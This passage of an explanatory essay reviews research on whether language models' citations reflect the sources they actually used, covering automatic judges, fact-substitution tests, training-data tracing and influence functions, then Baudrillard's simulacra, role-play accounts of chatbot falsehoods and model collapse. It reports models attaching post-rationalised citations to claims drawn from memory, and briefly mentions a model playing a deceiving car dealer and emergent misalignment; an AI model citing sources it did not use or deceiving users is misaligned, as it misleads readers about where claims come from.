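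Even the second figure depends on what counts as a claim. The instructions required evidence to go in the citations, but Haiku 4.5 often put it in the text of its answers. The software removed the citations before looking for claims, and classified only 345 of Haiku 4.5's 792 sentences as containing one, compared with 536 of GPT-5.4's 549.

None of these scores shows whether the model took the claim from the source it cites, which requires a different kind of experiment.

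### How well automatic judges agree with people

To find out whether an automatic judge is reliable, researchers have people label a sample of the same cases. They usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a person and a model each label 90 percent of citations as good and agree on 90 percent of them. Two judges who assigned labels at random at those rates would agree 82 percent of the time, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or only 0.44.

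| Judge | What it decided | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE, an entailment model | Whether the cited passages support a sentence (ALCE) | 0.70 |
| TRUE | Whether a citation is precise (ALCE) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o mini | Five classifications in the audit of search-augmented models, including faithfulness | 0.79 to 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | How far quotations support a clinical claim | 0.81 and 0.86 |
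| GPT-5 mini | The type of error in a research agent's sentence | 0.62 |

These results are fairly good, and the lower values don't always mean the judge was poor. Two people who independently labelled the research agents' errors agreed with a kappa of only 0.71, so some cases were probably ambiguous. However, the human labels covered only 70 clinical claims and 50 sentences from research agents, and the people who labelled the clinical claims also helped write the paper.

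A judge's mistakes also distort high scores more than middling ones. If a judge gets 10 percent of good citations and 10 percent of bad ones wrong, a system with 95 percent good citations will score 86 percent, while one with 50 percent will still score 50. Two excellent systems will therefore both look worse than they are, and the difference between them will look smaller.

An automatic judge's scores become less trustworthy when developers use the judge to improve the system. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, as scored by an entailment model. On factual questions, this raised recall by 8.6 points by the model's scoring, but by only 4.6 points by human scoring. Nearly half of the apparent improvement came from choosing answers that the model had scored too highly.

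A model used as a judge might also rate its own answers too highly. DeepSeek V4 Flash was both the judge and one of the 14 models in the clinical study. Zhang and colleagues repeated the judging with GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.3 and found no sign of this. But DeepSeek V4 Flash had also selected which sentences counted as claims, and they could not rule out that this affected the results.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

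The results for search engines in 2023 and Claude Opus 5 in 2026 are not directly comparable because they measure different kinds of support. For the search engines, whole web pages supported 51.5 percent of sentences. For Opus 5, short quotations supported 37.1 percent of clinical claims, and the figure was 85.1 percent when the judge could also use the rest of the guideline sections.

The score for the constructed answer about the Eiffel Tower depends heavily on what researchers count. Its citations support 60 percent of all its sentences and 75 percent of the sentences that have a citation. Its citation precision is 67 percent by ALCE's rule and 83 percent if partial support counts. If researchers scored whether the whole answer had full support, it would get 0.

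Citation recall also varies with the type of question or task. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the same version of ChatGPT, given the same number of passages, had a citation recall of 74 percent on ambiguous factual questions, 51 percent on "how" and "why" questions, and 21 percent on questions that required a list. Before Hirsch and colleagues made any changes to AI-Q, its recall was 58.7 percent on 20 research tasks and 64.5 percent on a different set of 50.

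A different definition of citation precision can even change how models rank within one study. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored seven models by ALCE's definition and by a new one. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 39.5 percent under ALCE's definition to 72.3 percent under the new one. Llama 2 7B fell from first place to sixth, and Llama 3 8B rose from sixth to first.

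## Finding which text an answer came from

Even when a cited page supports a claim, the model may have taken the claim from another page in its context or from its parametric memory. Wallat and colleagues therefore distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. To be faithful, it has to meet three conditions:

1. The document was among those the model had in its context.
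2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

A post-rationalised citation, which the model attached to a claim it already had in memory, meets the first two conditions but not the third.

Support scores can't detect whether a model used the document it cites, since the claim and the document are the same either way. The difference matters even when the page backs up the claim, because a model that starts from its own answer may pass over pages that disagree with it. Suppose a search for a country's prime minister returns four pages that name the new one and an outdated page that names the old one. A model that remembers the old name can cite the outdated page, and the citation will pass any check for support.

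Wallat and colleagues suggest two tests that a faithful citation should pass. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or rely on something else. If someone adds irrelevant material to the context and the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't show which penguin is the biggest, so the model shouldn't cite a passage just for containing it. The model cited 12 percent of the passages when they were chosen at random, and 57 percent when they were ones it had marked as relevant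 but not cited.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context. Citations changed in this way for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3 percent on a set based on other web pages.

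The replication also checked how often the model cited each passage with no words added. The model never cited passages it had not cited before, as expected, and always cited passages it had already cited for a different sentence. Counting citations anywhere in the answer therefore gave rates of 79 to 90 percent for the already cited passages, but the added words had caused none of these citations.

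The test shows that a few matching words can redirect a citation, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may have read Ledger's name in the article and then attached the wrong number. The replication also acknowledges that the model may have been following its instructions, since the words did now occur in the cartoon passage. The 57 percent figure is therefore better evidence of how easily citations can be redirected than of how often models answer from memory.

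### Changing a fact and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a version of the first test. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that gives the false number is using the passages, while one that repeats the original is answering from memory. They left out cases where the number also appeared in the question, because the model could have read it there.

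One question was when the Seljuk Empire began and ended. The researchers changed the starting date in the passages from 1037 to 1866. Qwen2.5 7B still wrote that the empire began in 1037, when Tughril Beg founded it, and cited passages 1 and 2. Neither passage contained that date, so the model must have supplied it from memory. Another question was when Apple made the first iPhone. The researchers changed the year in the passages to 1967, and the same model answered June 29, 1967. That answer is wrong, but it came from the passages the model cited.

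The rate of answering from memory is

p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the number of answers that repeat the original value and p_s is the number that give the substitute. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) calls this fraction the memorisation ratio. For Qwen2.5 7B, 35 answers repeated the original value and 391 gave the substitute, so the rate is 35/426, or 8.2 percent.

The main experiment put 800 factual questions to each of six open models, with five retrieved passages per question:

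| Model | Claims from memory | Share of those with a citation | Share of claims from context with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The two smallest models often gave no citations. The other four cited sources about as often for claims from memory as for claims from the context, so readers can infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by whether it has a citation.

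The largest model Abbas and colleagues tested has about 15 billion weights, so their study does not cover frontier models. The rate generally rose with size among the Qwen models, but extrapolating from this to systems many times larger would be risky. Llama 3.1 8B had nearly twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so how developers train a model seems to matter at least as much as its size.

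Larger models may also handle conflicts differently. When the altered passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, Qwen2.5 14B's answer gave that date but added that it might be an error. In 26 percent of the model's cases, its answers included both the true and the false value and disputed the source, while Qwen2.5 7B produced only one such answer. The researchers counted these answers as coming from the context. Without them, the 14B model's rate would be 20.0 percent.

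### What the rates depend on

The rates vary with how far the researchers moved the date:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the main experiment) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Models are more likely to reject an obviously wrong date, and a model that does so may have read the passage carefully. In the Seljuk example, the software treated years before 1600 as ordinary numbers and moved the date by more than 800 years, so the model was right to keep 1037. Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to implausible evidence, and they regard the smallest change as the fairest test.

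The prompt also affected the rate, which for the 7B model was 5.4 percent with no worked examples of cited answers and 12.6 percent with four. The number of retrieved passages had no clear effect.

The first version of the experiment gave much higher rates because the software had mistakenly changed the text of each passage but not its title. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could therefore have 2029 in its text, and a model that answered 2016 might have taken it from the heading. The researchers noticed this when people labelled a sample of answers without seeing the automatic labels. Changing the titles too, and dropping cases where the question gave the answer away, lowered the rate from 18.7 to 8.2 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 22.3 to 15.7 percent for Llama.

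Each label applies only to the number the researchers changed. In another case, the question was who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, and the altered passages dated the film to 1952. The model answered that Jerry Reed played the character and dated the film to 1977. The year came from memory, but Reed's name, the answer to the question, may well have come from the passages.

The test can also miss reliance on memory. Altering a passage makes it conflict with the model's memory, whereas in ordinary use the two mostly agree. A model that follows the altered passage can use the passage, but it may still have relied on memory when given the original.

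### Detecting answers from memory

Rerunning a system with altered passages for every answer is impractical, so Abbas and colleagues compared methods that need less computation on the same claims. They scored each method by how likely it was to rate a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the context. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the method measures | Average score |
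|---|---|
| Probabilities at the disputed number, with and without the passages | 0.79 |
| The same comparison over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| The effect of individual passages on the claim's probability | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether the passages entail the claim | 0.51 |

The best method compares what the model would predict with and without the passages. For a year v, one version calculates

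log p(v | question, passages) − log p(v | question)

Suppose a model gives "1889" a probability of 0.90 without any passages and 0.99 with them. The natural log of the probability rises by only about 0.1, which suggests that the model could already produce the date without the passages. For an obscure date, the probability might rise from 0.01 to 0.99, an increase of about 4.6 in the log, which suggests that the date came from the passages. Comparing whole sentences works less well because most of the words have nothing to do with the fact being checked.

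Entailment models did no better than chance on any of the six language models. The experiment shows that these entailment models often miss a changed date. Abbas and colleagues instead attribute the result to a model answering from memory and then citing a passage that agrees with what it wrote. That can't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage. A claim from memory therefore contradicted the passage it cited, and a competent checker should have detected this. Their explanation is a good one for ordinary use, where even a perfect check for support would accept a post-rationalised citation.

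The better method isn't accurate enough to use either. At best, 45 percent of the claims it flagged came from memory, so most of its warnings were false alarms. The main difficulty is that it tests whether the model can produce a claim from memory, and a model that can may still take its answer from the passages. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

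### When memory and context conflict

Researchers had been substituting false facts into passages for several years, mainly to learn whether a model would follow the passage or its memory. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) found that models relied on memory more when the original answer was a number or date than when it was a name. If this still holds, a test based mostly on dates will overstate how often models generally answer from memory.

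*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that a system trained to read several passages at once relied more on memory as its search results got worse. When the retrieved passages reliably contained an answer, the system repeated the original answer less than 3.6 percent of the time on one set of questions and 8.5 percent on another.

Chatbots can also follow a document too readily. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) reports that GPT-4o gave up a correct answer more than 60 percent of the time when the retrieved text contained a false one. Models in the study followed the text less when it was further from the truth, and more when their confidence in their own answer was lower. The first pattern matches the effect of larger date changes in Abbas and colleagues' experiment.

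The best evidence for a more recent commercial model comes from *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026). The study replaced the names, dates and numbers in the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones, while keeping the relationships between them. For instance, an article on the Apollo program became one about a space program that never existed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7 percent of questions about the original articles correctly and 92.3 percent of those about the invented versions. All nine models tested did worse at reasoning about invented content when the changes affected the answer.

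But the models rarely failed by giving the real answer. Only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of their wrong answers to those reasoning questions matched the fact in the original article (2.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6). The higher rates in *Cited but Unused* are consistent with this, because the altered passage about the Seljuk Empire still named the empire, whereas a fully invented article has no familiar name to prompt the model's memory. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names and numbers, accuracy fell as the share replaced approached half and then partly recovered, which suggests that a mixture of real and invented facts is particularly hard. They didn't ask the models for citations, so their results don't show how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 post-rationalises them.

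### How a model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internals of Llama 3.1 8B to see what makes it add a citation. They gave the model questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and a single document. In one run, the document contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"), and in the other it was a similar sentence about something else. They told the model to cite the document only if it used it.

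After the answer, the model had to choose between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop. The researchers measured the difference between the scores of these two tokens, D. They then copied parts of the network's activity from one run into the other and calculated

effect = (D_patched − D_irrelevant) / (D_relevant − D_irrelevant)

A value of 0 means the copied activity made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for citing. No single component controlled the decision. Restoring one component typically recovered at most 10 to 30 percent of the preference. Some components were necessary, however. For example, disrupting one attention head in the middle of the network removed more than 60 percent of the preference.

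One of the main signals was a name that appeared in both the document and the question. The network's activity at "Uganda" in the question differed between the two runs, although the question was the same. Copying that activity from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. The activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may choose its citations by a shortcut that runs alongside the process producing the answer. In support of this, amplifying the relevant components by 20 percent restored more than 90 percent of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were correct. A developer could therefore make a model cite more without making it rely more on its sources.

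The researchers did not trace how the model produced the answer, so the evidence for two separate processes is incomplete. Both might use the same information from the document. Matching names was also a very good strategy in this experiment because a document that mentioned Uganda nearly always gave its capital. A harder test would use a document about Uganda's climate that does not name the capital. Citing that document for the capital would be much stronger evidence of a crude shortcut.

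### Matching an answer with the training text

When a model answers with no document in its context, the only text that could have supplied the claim is its training data. Saying that the answer came from a particular document could mean that the document contains the same words, that it states the same fact, or that the model would have answered differently if it had not been trained on that document. A document can meet some of these conditions and not others, and each needs a different method to test.

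OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), finds stretches of text in a model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual ones and shows the user documents that contain them. The tool works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public.

The training data contain trillions of tokens, too many to read through for each answer. The tool instead uses an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To find a phrase, it repeatedly halves the list, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. With four trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps, so the tool can return results within seconds. The main difficulty is building and storing such a large index. The method also requires the full training data, which most developers of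 leading models don't release.

A match shows that the model could have learned the words from a document, but it doesn't prove that it did. The phrase "completed in 1889" occurs on many pages, and the model might have written the same sentence if any one of them had been missing. The OLMoTrace paper warns against treating the matching documents as causes of the output or as citations for it. A long, unusual passage is better evidence of copying, but if many websites carry it, the match can't show which copy the model learned from.

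Finding no match proves equally little, because a model could have learned the tower's date from a French page, or from one that says the tower opened a hundred years after the storming of the Bastille.

### Estimating the effect of leaving a document out

The most direct way to find out whether a document affected an answer would be to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and compare the answers. Doing this for every document would take billions of training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

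Let θ stand for the model's weights, L(z, θ) for the loss on document z, and f(θ) for the output of interest, such as the log-probability of "1889". Training minimises the average loss over N documents. If one document gets a small extra weight ε, the best weights become

θ(ε) = argmin_θ [(1/N) Σ_i L(z_i, θ) + ε L(z, θ)]

Setting ε to −1/N removes the document. The influence function assumes that the output changes in a straight line as ε moves away from 0, with the slope

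df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇L(z, θ) describes how the document affects the weights, and ∇f(θ) describes how changing the weights would affect the answer. H contains the second derivatives of the average loss, which indicate how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the weights. Leaving the document out changes the answer by about −1/N times the slope.

Suppose a model has a single weight, its estimate of the year the tower was completed. Three training documents give 1889 and one gives 1887. If the loss is half the squared error, the best estimate is the average, 1888.5. The slope of the loss for the 1887 document is then 1.5, so the formula gives a predicted increase of 0.375 in the estimate if that document is removed. Retraining on the other three documents would raise it by 0.5. The approximation is more accurate when each document is a smaller share of the data.

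The calculation is much harder for a language model. For a network with 52 billion weights, H has 52 billion rows and as many columns, so no computer could store it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), handled models up to that size by treating the layers separately and approximating each layer's part of H with much smaller matrices. They searched only part of the training data because they still had to calculate a gradient for every text they considered, which takes a lot of computation.

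The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights, which is not true of large networks. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their estimates as the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model, which may differ from the effect of retraining it from scratch.

They found that influence was usually spread over many training texts, although some mattered much more than others. The outputs they examined mostly did not seem to come from memorising a handful of texts. For smaller models, the most influential texts tended to share words with the output. For larger models, they were more often related in theme, and a text in one language could influence output in another. A text that mentioned two things in the opposite order to the query had much less influence than one that mentioned them in the same order.

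Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues compared influence with support in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for LLM Pretraining* (2024), using a model with 8 billion weights and more than 160 billion tokens of training text. Ordinary word-matching search was better at finding passages that stated a given fact, while a gradient-based method was better at finding passages that affected the model's answer. Some of the influential passages strengthened general patterns, such as which names are common or what kind of answer fits a certain type of question, without stating the fact. The two kinds of passage overlapped more as models grew and trained on more text.

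### Statements with no single source

Thousands of training documents probably give the date of the Eiffel Tower. Together they are the reason the model answers 1889. But removing any one of them would make almost no difference, so each has an influence close to zero. To measure their joint effect, researchers would have to retrain the model without them, which is practical only for small models.

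Other statements don't occur in any document. If a user asks in 2026 how old the tower is, a model can subtract 1889, a date it learned from its training text, from 2026 and answer 137 years. Similarly, no single document contains the whole of a fabricated citation, although its words get their meaning from human text in general.

Tracing should work best for a fact that occurs in only one training document, such as a private person's birthday. If the model gives the right date and would not have done so without that document, the document is the source. But Kalai and Vempala's work suggests that a pretrained model is also most likely to get such facts wrong.

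## Whether the output is a simulacrum in Baudrillard's sense

Some of a language model's statements have no single source, and a few scholars deny that its text has any original at all. They draw on the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, who argued that signs in modern societies had stopped standing for anything outside themselves. He called such signs simulacra. AI researchers also use the word, but for the characters that a language model plays.

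### The four phases of the image

*Simulacra and Simulations* (Baudrillard, 1988) begins with a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which an empire's mapmakers draw a map as large as the territory. In the story, the territory comes first and the map eventually rots. Baudrillard thinks the order has since reversed, so that the map produces the territory. He defines simulation as "the generation by models of a real without origin or reality", and calls the result the hyperreal. By "models" he means codes and formats that shape events in advance, not neural networks. A hijacking, for instance, follows a script that the media have already established.

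He distinguishes four successive phases of the image:

1. The image reflects something real.
2. It distorts the real thing.
3. It hides the fact that there is nothing real behind it.
4. It "bears no relation to any reality whatever", and Baudrillard calls it a pure simulacrum.

One of Baudrillard's examples is religious icons. In his view, people destroyed icons because they feared that the images represented nothing. They could have tolerated images that gave a distorted idea of God.

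Another example is closer to the problem with language models. Someone who pretends to be ill can stay in bed and claim to be ill, but someone who simulates an illness produces some of its symptoms, so a doctor can't easily tell whether they are ill. Similarly, a false answer from a chatbot can have all the outward signs of a true one, such as an exact date and a numbered reference.

A model's statements about the Eiffel Tower could fall into at least three of the four phases:

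| Phase | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Reflects a reality | The tower was completed in 1889 |
| Distorts it | The tower was completed in 1887 |
| Hides an absence | A reference to an article about the tower that nobody wrote |
| Has no relation to any reality | No obvious example |

The last row is hard to fill because even a sentence that gives a false date for the tower is related to the tower. Without that relation, the sentence couldn't be wrong about it.

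### Stories, hallucinations and users' posts

Lutostański (2026), in *Beyond Fiction*, nevertheless puts AI-generated stories in the fourth phase. He asked Claude for ten very short stories about a Polish university teacher and analysed one closely. In that story, set in 1981, a mathematics professor called Jan Kowalski must choose between keeping his position and joining his students in the Solidarity protests. Lutostański argues that "Solidarity" and "Jan Kowalski" are floating signs that the model produced because they were probable, and that the story has no relation to any reality.

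Lutostański's example works against him, because Solidarity was a real movement and the story puts it in the right country and year. The character Jan Kowalski is invented, but so are most characters in stories by people. Lutostański has a better argument about fiction. On one theory he discusses, a text is fiction only if someone intends to signal that it is invented, and he denies that a model can intend this. If he is right, the story may not count as fiction, but it could still mention a real movement.

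*Into the Hyperreal* (Banerjee, 2026) applies Baudrillard to factual errors, comparing hallucination with online trolling. In both, a statement gains authority because it is visible and fits a familiar genre, whether or not there is evidence for it. Banerjee argues that corrections often fail to restore the connection with reality and only add to the material in circulation.

Quelhas Freire (2024), in *Simulating Subjectivity*, is more interested in labour. Platforms have long profited from what their users write for free. In his view, a chatbot automates the users' role by generating communication without them. He calls the recorded human communication that models train on a "digital common" and mentions the sale of Reddit posts as training data. He also describes this common as a precondition for the models' output. That is hard to reconcile with the idea of a text without an origin, since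 much of the text comes from the posts.

Baudrillard wrote a little about AI. According to The Week's *Jean Baudrillard philosopher who predicted artificial intelligence thirty years before ChatGPT* (2025), he worried that people who handed their intelligence over to machines could postpone thinking indefinitely. This concern is about users, and it would apply even if everything the machines produced were true.

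### What would make the claim true or false

"The output is a simulacrum" could mean several things that evidence can bear on:

- Origin: the text does not descend from anyone's contact with the world.
- Dependence: the text would be the same if the facts were different.
- Repair: once invented text is in circulation, nobody can reliably separate it from the rest.

The claim that the output has no origin is false for ordinary models. They train on text by people who saw the tower, or who read the work of others who had, and this history is an origin even if it doesn't give a model any understanding.

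The claim about dependence is also false as a general rule. If builders had finished the tower in 1890, most of the training text would give that year and so would most models. The claim is much more plausible for a stranger's birthday that the model never learned, because the model would guess the same date whatever the real one was. It also holds for many details of fabricated references.

The evidence on the claim about repair is mixed. Some invented articles now have entries in Google Scholar because papers cited them, which is a fairly good example of Baudrillard's map that comes before its territory. Yet researchers discovered this by comparing references with other records, so they could still tell real articles from invented ones.

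### Simulacra as characters

*Simulators*, by the pseudonymous researcher Janus (2022), uses Baudrillard's vocabulary for a different idea. It calls a pretrained model a simulator and the characters in the text it generates simulacra. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern a student taking an exam but aren't at fault if the student gives a wrong answer. One network can generate an expert and a crank in the same scene, and neither character's opinions have to be attributed to the network.

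Janus cites Baudrillard for the idea that machines can reproduce the real indefinitely, but does not adopt his view that nothing lies behind the signs. A simulacrum in Janus's sense might be a historian who gives the correct date for the Eiffel Tower. The account also explains some false answers, because a pretrained model predicts what people would write. It should therefore continue a crank's text with more errors, even if it could complete an encyclopedia entry correctly.

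The comparison can mislead readers who take it as a description of how the network works. In a comment on *Simulators*, Oliver Habryka objects that prediction can require abilities that the original writer didn't use. A web page might list large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer could have started with the primes and multiplied them, but the product comes first on the page, so a network must factor it to predict what follows. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, accepts that the comparison is not literally true but finds it useful for a first guess at how a pretrained model will continue a text.

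### Who asserts the text

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the idea of role play to explain what happens when a chatbot gives false information. In their view, a chatbot has no literal beliefs or intentions, so it can't make an honest mistake or deliberately deceive anyone, and can only play a character who does.

Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it tells a user that France are the champions. On the role-play account, the model is playing a helpful, knowledgeable person answering in 2018, and doesn't itself believe the claim. Nobody literally asserts the sentence, much as an actor doesn't assert the lines of a play. But a line about France in a play can still be true or false, so the text isn't a simulacrum in Baudrillard's sense merely because nobody asserts it.

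Shanahan and colleagues compare a model to an improvising actor who hasn't settled on a character. A chatbot asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions doesn't choose one. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final reply, the chatbot may name a different object.

They also suggest ways to tell three kinds of false statement apart:

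| What the model is doing | How its answers should behave |
|---|---|
| Making something up | They vary widely when the user regenerates them |
| Playing an honest character with false information | They stay much the same |
| Playing a deceiver | They may stay the same in one conversation but change with what the listener knows |

For example, a model playing a dishonest car dealer would mislead one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on which fact each buyer already knew. A person could expose the deception by playing both buyers in separate conversations.

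The test for made-up answers depends on the settings, because a model run at a very low temperature will repeat almost any answer. Fine-tuning may also make it less reliable. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about each next token, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible token. An entropy of 0 means the model is certain. For a fine-tuned Llama model with 70 billion weights, the median entropy was 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web text. An entropy of 0.02 is what results when one token has a probability of about 99.7 percent and another has the rest, while 1.74 is equivalent to a choice between nearly six equally likely tokens. If a fine-tuned model is this certain about most of what it writes, its invented answers could also vary little.

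### Whether fine-tuned models still only play a part

Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to models without fine-tuning and warned that the distinction between the simulator and its characters might start to break down after fine-tuning. Asvin G. and Lindsey found some evidence of this. They gave five fine-tuned models answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the other models. Each model was more certain of the next token when it read its own answers. The version of Llama that had only been pretrained showed hardly any such difference.

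The effect also occurred when the models played pirates or scientists, but Llama's entropy was lowest when it both wrote and read the text as the default assistant. On open-ended questions, fine-tuned models had usually settled on a topic before they produced the first word, unlike the improviser in the game of twenty questions. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that fine-tuning moves a model from simulating the assistant towards "enaction", in which it treats the assistant's words as its own actions. Their results fit this description, but a model can recognise its own text without vouching for what the text says.

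Researchers can also study the question by comparing the character's statements with the network's internal state. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play people whose beliefs conflict with the modern consensus, such as Aristotle, who thought the Sun went around the Earth. They used probes to check whether the models' internal representation of truth changed along with their statements.

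Prompts, examples in the context and ordinary fine-tuning changed what the models said but had little effect on the representation. Open Character Training, a more thorough way to train a character, shifted the representation somewhat, most clearly in the larger model. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, shifted it the most.

A model prompted to play Aristotle therefore seems to retain information that contradicts what it says in character. This supports Janus's distinction between the network and its characters, and is further evidence against the idea that nothing in the system is related to the facts. However, the experiment can't easily separate truth from modern opinion, because the characters were chosen for disagreeing with modern opinion.

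### A thesis about everything

Baudrillard's argument covers more than machines. He claims that Disneyland is presented as imaginary so that people will believe the rest of America is real, when Los Angeles and the country around it are already hyperreal. If he is right, a human journalist's report on the Eiffel Tower is also hyperreal, so his argument can't show that a language model's text is less connected to the tower than the journalist's.

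A defender can reply that something may be true of a whole culture and still be clearest in one part of it. Language models produce text faster than people can check it, and can do so without an event to write about. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument one about degree. Someone would have to measure how much of the text is invented and how often readers notice, and to do that they would have to tell invented text from the rest.

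Baudrillard calls it "a false problem" to want to restore the truth beneath a simulacrum. He discusses a bombing in Italy that could be the work of left-wing extremists, right-wing provocateurs, centrists or the police. He holds that all of these interpretations are equally true and that looking for proof doesn't settle the matter. On this view, a reference to a real article and one to an invented article would be equally good, but a reader who looks for both articles will find only the real one.

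Someone sympathetic to Banerjee could drop this conclusion and still warn that corrections often fail, for example because an invented reference spreads faster than any notice about it. That could well be true, and researchers could test it by following corrected papers and counting how many later authors still copy the reference.

### Writing without an author

In *Does Writing have a Future?*, Gunkel objects to the assumptions behind such complaints. He traces them to logocentrism, the view that language expresses an external reality. In Aristotle's classic version, things cause thoughts, speech expresses the thoughts, and writing records the speech. Anyone who holds this view will find a language model alarming, since it writes without a thought or a voice.

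Gunkel thinks the model exposes a mistake in the view. Following the critic Roland Barthes, he argues that the author is a modern invention and that readers produce a text's meaning. He also adopts the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's claim that words get their meaning from their differences from other words. He illustrates this with a dictionary, in which every definition leads to more words, although Harnad used the same example to argue that a system of words alone cannot supply meaning.

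Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, similarly question the distinction between appearance and reality in debates about chatbots. Their challenge applies to arguments that use Baudrillard as well as to more traditional complaints. Lutostański concludes that a story only simulates fiction because no author intended it, but if readers supply the meaning, the story could simply be fiction.

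This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that text must be meaningless without an author, but it is much less helpful to someone who wants to rely on the text. Readers can give meaning to the title of an invented article, but the article still doesn't exist. A defender of Gunkel could answer that he was only discussing meaning. In that case, his argument doesn't answer the questions about truth and sources.

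### Training on generated text

If each model trained only on the output of the one before it, the text would come closer to being a copy without an original. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tried this with a small language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. The models lost rare material first. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about building medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

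A simple example shows how rare cases disappear. Suppose there are 1,000 documents with one fact in each. Nine common facts occur in 100 documents each, and 100 rare facts occur in one document each. A model learns these frequencies perfectly and generates 1,000 new documents by drawing facts at random. The chance that a particular rare fact occurs in none of them is

(1 − 1/1000)^1000 ≈ 0.37

The next model then has no way to learn that fact. Over several generations, the average number of rare facts left is:

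| Generation | Rare facts left |
|---|---|
| Original documents | 100 |
| 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 5 | 27 |
| 10 | 16 |

The nine common facts almost certainly survive all ten generations. The surviving rare facts become more frequent on average, so a reader who saw only the latest documents would not notice anything missing.

In this example, everything the tenth model produces is still true. The text has lost much of what the original documents contained, but it is still related to the world. Real models also introduce errors, which later models copy, and operators often use settings that favour probable text, which removes rare cases faster. The passage about jackrabbits is probably the best candidate for Baudrillard's fourth phase, but producing it took an unusual procedure.

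### Keeping the original data

The procedure was unusual because developers don't normally throw away their old data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in each round of training, the models became only slightly worse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept all the earlier data and added each model's output to it, and their language models did not collapse.

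They also proved a result for linear regression, a much simpler method that fits a straight-line relationship to data. If each generation replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, n. If the data accumulate, the error is multiplied by only

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After ten generations this is about 1.55, compared with 10 for replacement, and it never exceeds 1.65. In the example with 1,000 documents, no rare fact can disappear from the training data if the originals stay in it.

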